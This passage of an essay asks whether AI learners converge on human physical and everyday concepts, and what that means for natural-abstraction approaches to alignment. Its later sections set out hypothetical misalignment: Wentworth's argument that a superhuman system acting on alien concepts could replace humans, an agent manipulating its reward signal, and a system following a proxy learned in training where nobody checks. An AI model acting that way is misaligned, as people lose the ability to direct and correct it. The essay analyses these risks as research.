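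The networks given more positions also made better predictions, so anyone who selected networks for accuracy would have kept the Keplerian ones and discarded the Newtonian ones. Newton's theory has other advantages, such as explaining how planets disturb each other's orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based networks would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this or repeat Vafa's test of learning from a few forces. One can read the force off these networks, but we don't know whether they would use it for anything new.

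For a single planet and a fixed sun, Kepler's quantities and Newton's contain the same information. If a planet at distance *r* from a sun of mass *M* has speed *v*, and *a* is half the length of its ellipse, then 1/*a* = 2/*r* − *v*²/*GM*. With *GM* = 1, *r* = 1 and *v* = 1.2, *a* is about 1.8. So the two kinds of network could be translated into each other, as we would expect from the theorem on natural latents, but they make different quantities easy to use. A structural realist could call this agreement, but it is agreement about the shapes of orbits, which van Fraassen also accepts.

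### Learners that choose between formulations

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) aimed to have networks find physical quantities for themselves, with minimal prior assumptions about physics. Many later designs assumed more. For instance, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbits in 2023, but Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

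Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, let the network learn either of two formulations of mechanics. Both derive a system's motion from a single function, which is kinetic plus potential energy in Hamilton's formulation and kinetic minus potential energy in Lagrange's. Each formulation has its own rule for turning the function into accelerations. For a weight on a spring with position *x* and velocity *y*, in suitable units, the two functions are *y*²/2 + *x*²/2 and *y*²/2 − *x*²/2, and both rules give an acceleration of −*x*.

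Their network learns one function for each system. A final layer, shared by all the systems, turns these functions into accelerations by weighting 172 possible terms, including those needed for both rules. The designers therefore built in the assumption that a single function governs each system, but left the network to learn which function and which rule.

Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of several systems, varying only the random starting values. The networks gave different weights to the terms, but the main pattern of activity in the final layer was strongly correlated across networks. Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists do agree. However, they mention in an appendix that for the simple systems this pattern mostly corresponds to the true acceleration. Any networks that predict the acceleration correctly will have this in common, so the result is evidence of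 shared predictions more than of shared theories.

Their second experiment is more informative. They trained 1,000 networks on a spring, then added a pendulum, gravity, a spring at speeds near that of light, and two invented systems. As they added systems, the networks relied on fewer terms. When trained on only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks had a function like Hamilton's. Once gravity was added, the networks shifted towards Lagrange's. On a double pendulum, Lagrange's formulation matched the final layer with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for Hamilton's.

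The choice of variables explains much of this apparent convergence on one true theory. Hamilton's rule requires momentum, but the designers supplied velocity. The two are proportional at low speeds. At 60% of the speed of light, Lagrange's rule directly gives the correct acceleration for the spring, −0.51*x*, whereas Hamilton's rule gives −*x* if we treat the velocity as momentum. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of coordinates rules out an accurate Hamiltonian theory and makes the result unsurprising. Training order also mattered, because networks trained on the harder systems first emphasized different terms.

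Physicists generally regard the two formulations as equivalent, since one can convert either into the other. If half the networks had settled on each, a structural realist would probably have said that the networks agreed. But someone who identifies structure with equations has to say which equations, because the two formulations use different functions, variables and rules. The conversion does preserve the set of possible motions and the quantities that stay constant during them, such as energy. These are a reasonable candidate for the shared structure, although they are more abstract than the equations that Fresnel and Maxwell had in common.

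Agreement can also come from a shared preference for simple formulas. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) proves that when several laws fit the data, a certain kind of search needn't settle on one of them, though a penalty on complexity steers it towards concise ones. Fu and colleagues used such a penalty, which may explain some of the agreement between their networks.

### A program that defines its own quantities

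*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes down its concepts and laws explicitly. The program analyses 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, inclined planes and planets, starting from noisy measurements of position, length and time. In one experiment, a ball hangs from a fixed spring, and the program can define the ball's mass as the distance the spring stretches, which physicists call gravitational mass. It can also define mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring, which physicists call inertial mass. The program finds that the two values agree and keeps only one definition. Similar agreement, on a much larger scale, convinced Poincaré that atoms exist.

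The program discovers energy in stages. In elastic collisions, it finds that the total of *mv*² stays the same (omitting the usual factor of ½). This fails for a ball on a spring, so the program adds simple terms until it finds a constant total, *mv*² + *kx*², where *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *x* is how far it is stretched. If a ball of mass 1 starts from rest at *x* = 0.5 on a spring of stiffness 4, *mv*² rises from 0 to 1 as *kx*² falls from 1 to 0. Adding terms for gravity leads to a general law of energy conservation, and the program finds Newton's second law in a similar way. On average, it defined about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. The order of discovery varied a lot over ten runs, but the important concepts kept recurring.

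Fang and colleagues say that the program has no prior physical knowledge, which seems overstated. They specified which objects were balls and which were springs, and they chose the experiments. They allowed it only algebra and differentiation, and had it try simple forms such as α*x* + β*y*. It turns conserved quantities into concepts because they designed it to. They also supplied a template for permanent properties of an object, which the program can measure using a standard object. That template and a ball on a spring provide most of what is needed to form the concept of mass.

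The program shows that a few general rules for forming concepts can lead, by more than one route, to many of the quantities in a mechanics textbook. It provides much less evidence about entities. It can define new properties of balls and springs, but it has no way to propose a new kind of object, whether a mistaken one like caloric or a real one like the atom.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

Large language models can propose any entities, but they were trained on physics textbooks, so rediscovering Newton's law would prove little. Vafa and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor.

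Changing the laws is a better solution. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, had eleven newer models design experiments in simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours. The strongest models succeeded in half of the worlds but consistently failed in those where they had to uncover hidden structure, the part of the task that most resembles discovering something unobservable. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) let models move objects and build tools in a world with altered laws, without telling them that there was anything to find. Only one of the twelve made any discoveries.

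These results show that skill with known physics is a poor guide to skill at finding new laws. They don't show that language models can't do such work, since models have been improving quickly. Comparing what different models find in the worlds with hidden structure would be a fairly direct test of whether learners agree about unobservable things, but we can't do this until models succeed there more often.

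### Invariance instead of likelihood

The philosophical debate has also influenced proposals for training learners. Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that learners should look for what stays the same across circumstances. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts a model to make its training data as probable as possible, so the model would repeat that Berlin is the capital of France if that claim appeared often enough in its training text. People trust that Paris is the capital because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all agree. Lopez-Paz draws on Poincaré and Worrall to argue that the invariants worth learning are relations and mechanisms, not objects or observed states.

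He gives an example in which *X*₁ causes *Y*, and *Y* causes *X*₂. In each environment, both *X*₁ and the noise in *Y* have variance *e*², while the noise in *X*₂ always has variance 1. The most accurate linear prediction of *Y* uses both of the other quantities:

*X*₁/(*e*² + 1) + *e*²*X*₂/(*e*² + 1)

The weights are 0.5 and 0.5 when *e* = 1, but 0.2 and 0.8 when *e* = 2. If we use only *X*₁, the best prediction is *X*₁ itself in every environment. This rule describes how the world produces *Y*, but at *e* = 2 its average squared error is 4, compared with 0.8 for the rule that uses both variables. Training for accuracy therefore favors the rule with both variables over the causal law.

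The invariant rule doesn't always predict better in new environments. If we keep the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and move to an environment where *e* = 0.5, the error is 0.65, compared with 0.25 for *X*₁ alone. At *e* = 3, it is 1, compared with 9 for *X*₁ alone. The invariant rule is better for learning what causes *Y*, but to choose a rule for predicting *Y*, we have to know how the environment is likely to change.

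In 2019 Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, a training method based on this idea, but he concedes that there was only limited evidence that it beat ordinary training. He now suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common, though he points out that this can't remove errors that run through all of the model's training data. He also considers the objection that a model with enough data would see every environment anyway, and replies that the world keeps producing new ones.

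Structural realism gives this programme less support than he suggests. Worrall's argument is about what survives when scientists change their theories, not what stays constant across circumstances. A search for invariants, like the theorem on natural latents, would have given physicists no reason to reject Fresnel's ether. The Paris example also concerns a fact about a particular thing, and we accept it for the same reason we accept a stable relation. Looking for invariance may be a good policy, but it doesn't favour structure over entities.

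Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no general recipe for choosing which changes a truth should survive. This choice matters in the orbit experiments. During a single orbit, the shape of the ellipse stays the same while the force changes from moment to moment. Across all the orbits that Liu and colleagues simulated, "planets move in ellipses" holds just as reliably as the inverse-square law. Searching those data for invariance would therefore give no basis for choosing Newton's law over Kepler's unless the simulations included a second massive planet, whose pull would stop the orbits from being exact ellipses.

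## What each answer means for natural-abstraction hopes

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People state goals in human concepts, but a trained network computes with its own internal numbers. If capable learners arrive at roughly our concepts, we could find those concepts inside a system that has learned far more than we have, or translate our instructions into its terms. Wentworth's version of this hope, described in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is to look through a system's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the system's own search for plans towards it.

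### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, has written that an AI's thoughts won't consist of our concepts and will be "utterly alien". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this belief explains most of their disagreement. He gives it a 10–20% chance of being basically right, and thinks that if natural abstraction fails, a 99% probability of doom is reasonable. His simplified argument for doom goes like this:

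1. People will build superhuman systems that pursue goals, and will have almost no bargaining power against them.
2. If natural abstraction fails, no faithful translation of human concepts will fit inside these systems. (More realistically, the translation will be so long that nobody can install it accurately.)
3. Such a system can't reliably follow instructions, because nothing in it corresponds to what the words mean. If it aims to keep "humans" around, it will use its own version of that category, and may replace us with something cheaper that fits.
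4. Sooner or later a powerful system will act where its version of a concept and ours come apart, and we will die.

If natural abstraction mostly holds, the translation is faithful and fairly short, so the second step fails.

Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than his earlier statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts to do with action, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand", for example, depends on what takes a person effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He puts human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) in this group. Evidence that networks share a category like "dog" is therefore weak evidence about the concepts that worry him most.

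Several readers answered that a system can't predict people well without some model of what they value, because values affect behaviour. Lucius Bushnaq extends this to values that people profess but don't live up to. A system could predict people better if it knew what they were trying to say about their values, just as a teacher can more easily predict her students' mistakes on a problem if she knows the right answer.

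This seems right, but natural abstraction would solve only part of the problem, because a system can represent our values without acting on them. Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about how to make it act on them, since he doubts that current methods can reliably make a system pursue a chosen goal even when a good translation exists. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, so he hopes to redirect the system's search instead.

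### If neither structure nor categories converge

In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, as patterns in the fields, but it never reasons with the concept of a person. It can still hold a conversation by calculating the effects of the sounds it could play.

Another participant asks why this would matter, since we could tell the system to run a company in a way we would accept, and it could predict our answer to any question about what counts as "the company" or "accepting". The reply is that this works only while a real person is there to give the answers. When the system acts where nobody can check, "what people would accept" means whatever it learned to calculate in training. That calculation matched people's answers during training, but it might have been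 tracking something else, such as the sounds in a particular room.

Ebenezer Dukakis objects that this is just the familiar risk that a learner will generalize badly, and that progress on generalization should reduce it. He is right that a system with ordinary concepts could fail in the same way. But if a system's concepts are alien, we also can't look inside to find out what it has learned, so we can only judge it by its behaviour.

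No computer could simulate the world from quantum fields, so this is a deliberately extreme example. Wentworth also has an argument from physics that even a superintelligence would need summaries. When gas molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows. After a short time, almost nothing helps any mind predict the gas except its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The argument is convincing for gases, but nobody has a comparable one for companies or people.

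David Jilk offers a different reassurance, that a system sharing none of our concepts couldn't read our science and might need decades to redo the experiments, during which we could unplug it. This depends on the system being unable to use our books, but the quantum-field system can use them by predicting what someone who has read them will do.

### If structure converges but categories do not

Suppose instead that an AI agrees with us about how things are related but doesn't share our categories. We would then have to use the relations to work out which part of its model corresponds to which part of ours. Schnaus's experiment with images and names showed that this can work. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested how well this works with different numbers of concepts. They tried thousands of ways to pair concepts learned from text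 with those learned from labelled images, and checked whether pairings with more correct matches also made the similarities between concepts agree better. The correlation was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30 and 0.98 with 300. In a larger set, each concept has more relations that distinguish it from the others.

The remaining errors are mostly confusions between similar things. When Roads and Love swapped two concepts of the same kind, such as "pear" and "apple", the agreement fell by an average of 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different kinds, such as "pear" and "violin". Confusing similar things is a smaller error, but it is also the hardest kind to detect from structure. Wentworth worries about an error of this kind, in which a system preserves something that is almost human.

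When a structure is symmetric, we can't tell from its relations alone which match is right. North, east, south and west are related like the corners of a square, since each is next to two of the others and opposite the third. Suppose an AI has four concepts with the same relations, numbered 1 to 4 around the square. North could match any of the four. East must then match one of that concept's two neighbors, which determines the matches for south and west. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible pairings preserve every relation, and we need outside information to choose between them.

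| What both sides agree on | Matches left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| North is 1 | 2 |
| North is 1 and south is 3 | 2 |
| North is 1 and east is 2 | 1 |

If north is 1, south has to be 3, so agreeing on south adds no information. East could still be 2 or 4, and one more example shows which.

Mathematicians have studied how many examples a structure needs. In *Fixing Numbers of Graphs and Groups* (2009), Gibbons and Laison define the fixing number of a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) as the smallest number of points we must label to remove every symmetry. For a square it is two. *On The Fixed Number of Graphs* (2015) uses a stricter measure, the smallest number that is enough whichever points we choose. For a square this is three, because labelling two opposite corners leaves a symmetry that swaps the other two.

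Almost all graphs have no symmetry, so we can tell their points apart without any labelled examples. At the other extreme, if every point is joined to every other, we have to label all but one. Roads and Love found the same difficulty with concepts, which they couldn't match if all were equally similar to one another.

Any example that rules out a possible match rules out at least half of those remaining, so a structure with a million symmetries needs at most 19 well-chosen examples. But if a structure has thirty separate parts, each with its own mirror image, we need an example from every part, because examples from the other parts can't settle how to match it.

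Symmetry could matter a great deal for values. If five outcomes are evenly spaced on a line from worst to best, reversing the line keeps all the distances the same, so a match based only on similarity could mistake the worst outcome for the best. Agreeing on any one outcome except the neutral one in the middle would prevent this mistake. In practice we would have many such examples, because people pursue what they think is good and avoid what they think is bad. It would be much harder to find a hidden symmetry in a part of the model that we had no reason to ask about.

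Hidden symmetries cause trouble in real systems. CycleGAN translates between two collections of images, such as horses and zebras, without examples of matching pairs. It requires each translated image to look as if it belongs to the other collection, and to turn back into the original when translated back. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, 2020) proved that the exact solutions correspond one to one with the symmetries of the collections, meaning the ways to rearrange the images that leave their probabilities unchanged. Experiments showed that networks can learn these unwanted rearrangements, so a translation can meet both requirements and still be useless.

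Real concepts have more relations than these tests use, so exact symmetries should be rarer among them. But when two sets of similarities agree only roughly, a wrong match can fit better than the right one. Using more kinds of evidence reduces this problem. Roads and Love scored a set of concepts 1 if no wrong match beat the right one and 0 if every wrong match did. For sets of ten concepts, adding similarities learned from sound raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.61.

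Even the right match leaves the boundaries of categories open. If an AI divides blue in two, as Russian does, we can combine the two categories. But if our boundary between blue and green runs through the middle of one of its categories, no combination of its categories will give us ours. We would have to draw a new boundary within that category, using examples close to the boundary. On a single scale, seven yes-or-no questions are enough to locate a boundary to within 1% of the scale's length, because each halves the remaining range. But a category such as "harm" depends on many things at once, and people often disagree about the borderline cases. For such a category, we can still hope to give instructions about clear cases, but we would need many more examples before we could trust a powerful system with unclear ones.

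### Restating a goal when the model changes

An AI that replaces its model of the world may have to translate its own goal into the new model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model. When the model is replaced, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to restate it before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The crisis can be avoided by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because we care about the world rather than the signal, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

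He proposes to map each state *s* of the new model to states *t* of the old one, with probabilities P(*t* | *s*). The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

*U*new(*s*) = Σ P(*t* | *s*) *U*old(*t*)

To find the map from the new model to the old, de Blanc also uses a second map from the old model to the new, and looks for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. For example, if we translate a new state into the old model, work out what an action would do there, and translate the result back, it should agree with the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures the disagreements with Kullback–Leibler divergence and has a program search for the maps that minimize the total.

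He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program matched the two ends correctly, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as it should be.

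The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. This is a reasonable compromise, but we can't tell from the two models whether the programmer wanted the agent one step from the end or two steps from the start.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and would take too much computation for large ones. The search also got stuck on several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs.

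Symmetry is a deeper problem, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the labels given to their states. Suppose an agent lives in four identical rooms arranged in a ring, can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and wants to be in one particular room. Even if its new model also has four rooms in a ring, there are four perfect maps between the models, and three of them send it to the wrong room. The agent could choose correctly if it remembered which room it was in when it changed models, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't use this information.

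The method also translates goals that it shouldn't. It has to map every new state to something in the old model, so it would translate even a goal about the amount of caloric in a room. A large remaining disagreement between the models could serve as a warning, but the agent would still need a rule for when to give up a goal.

### If everyday categories last while physics changes

Another of de Blanc's examples shows how to make such a crisis milder. An agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all. The problem arises because the goal includes a theory of what temperature consists of. If entities are patterns at a scale, the agent can still find temperature in its new model. A goal that mentioned only temperature would leave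 the agent to work out which quantum states have the right temperature.

So this case leaves most of the hope intact. An AI could have a physics that no human understands and still pick out trees, rivers and people much as we do, and we could state goals in those terms. Wentworth's mathematics would provide only part of what such a system needs. He says we may learn from natural latents which variables appear in large-scale laws, but not much about the laws themselves.

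However, some everyday categories are less likely to be shared than others. A commenter on Wentworth's plan argues that "love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" come naturally to us because of how our minds work, and may not come naturally to an AI. Yudkowsky makes the same point about reflective concepts. An AI might still learn them, since it would have good reason to study us, but it might need a much longer description to express them.

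A category is also reliable only within the range where people have used it. Nearly everything we meet is clearly a person or clearly not. If a powerful system could run detailed copies of human brains on computers, it might create billions of things unlike any we have had to classify. Even a perfect translation of "person" wouldn't settle how the system should treat them, because we haven't decided that ourselves.

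### What should change each side's mind

The optimist can argue that the world pushes learners towards summaries, as it does with gases. Human concepts form a large and irregular web of relations, so a modest number of examples should be enough to match most of it, and people can provide millions. As long as developers keep training networks on our data, it may not matter for now whether the networks agree with us because they share our world or because they learn from that data.

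Optimists should worry more if human concepts get harder to find as systems become more capable. Researchers could check this by tracking how complicated a map they need to locate a familiar concept such as "dog" in successive systems, and how often the map fails on cases unlike those used to fit it. Wentworth's own account of a world without natural abstraction predicts that the maps will become more complicated and fail more often. If that happened even for a concept as familiar as "dog", there would be little hope of locating human values.

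The pessimist can reply that safety depends on the concepts that are least likely to be shared. People can give examples only for situations they can judge, and a superhuman system will often act in situations they can't. A system that searches for the outcome it rates highest will also tend to find cases where the translation between its concepts and ours is wrong, because an outcome can score highly there without being what we meant.

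A pessimist should become more hopeful if researchers used a simple map to find corrigibility in several systems with different designs and training data. The map would have to hold up on new kinds of cases, and changing the concept inside a system would have to change the system's behaviour in the expected way. Finding the concept "easy to understand" would be a weaker test, because Yudkowsky already thinks that concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI. Neither result would resolve his doubt about pointing a system at a goal. To do that, researchers would have to define a system's goal using a concept they had found inside it, and show that the system kept to that goal in situations unlike any in its training.
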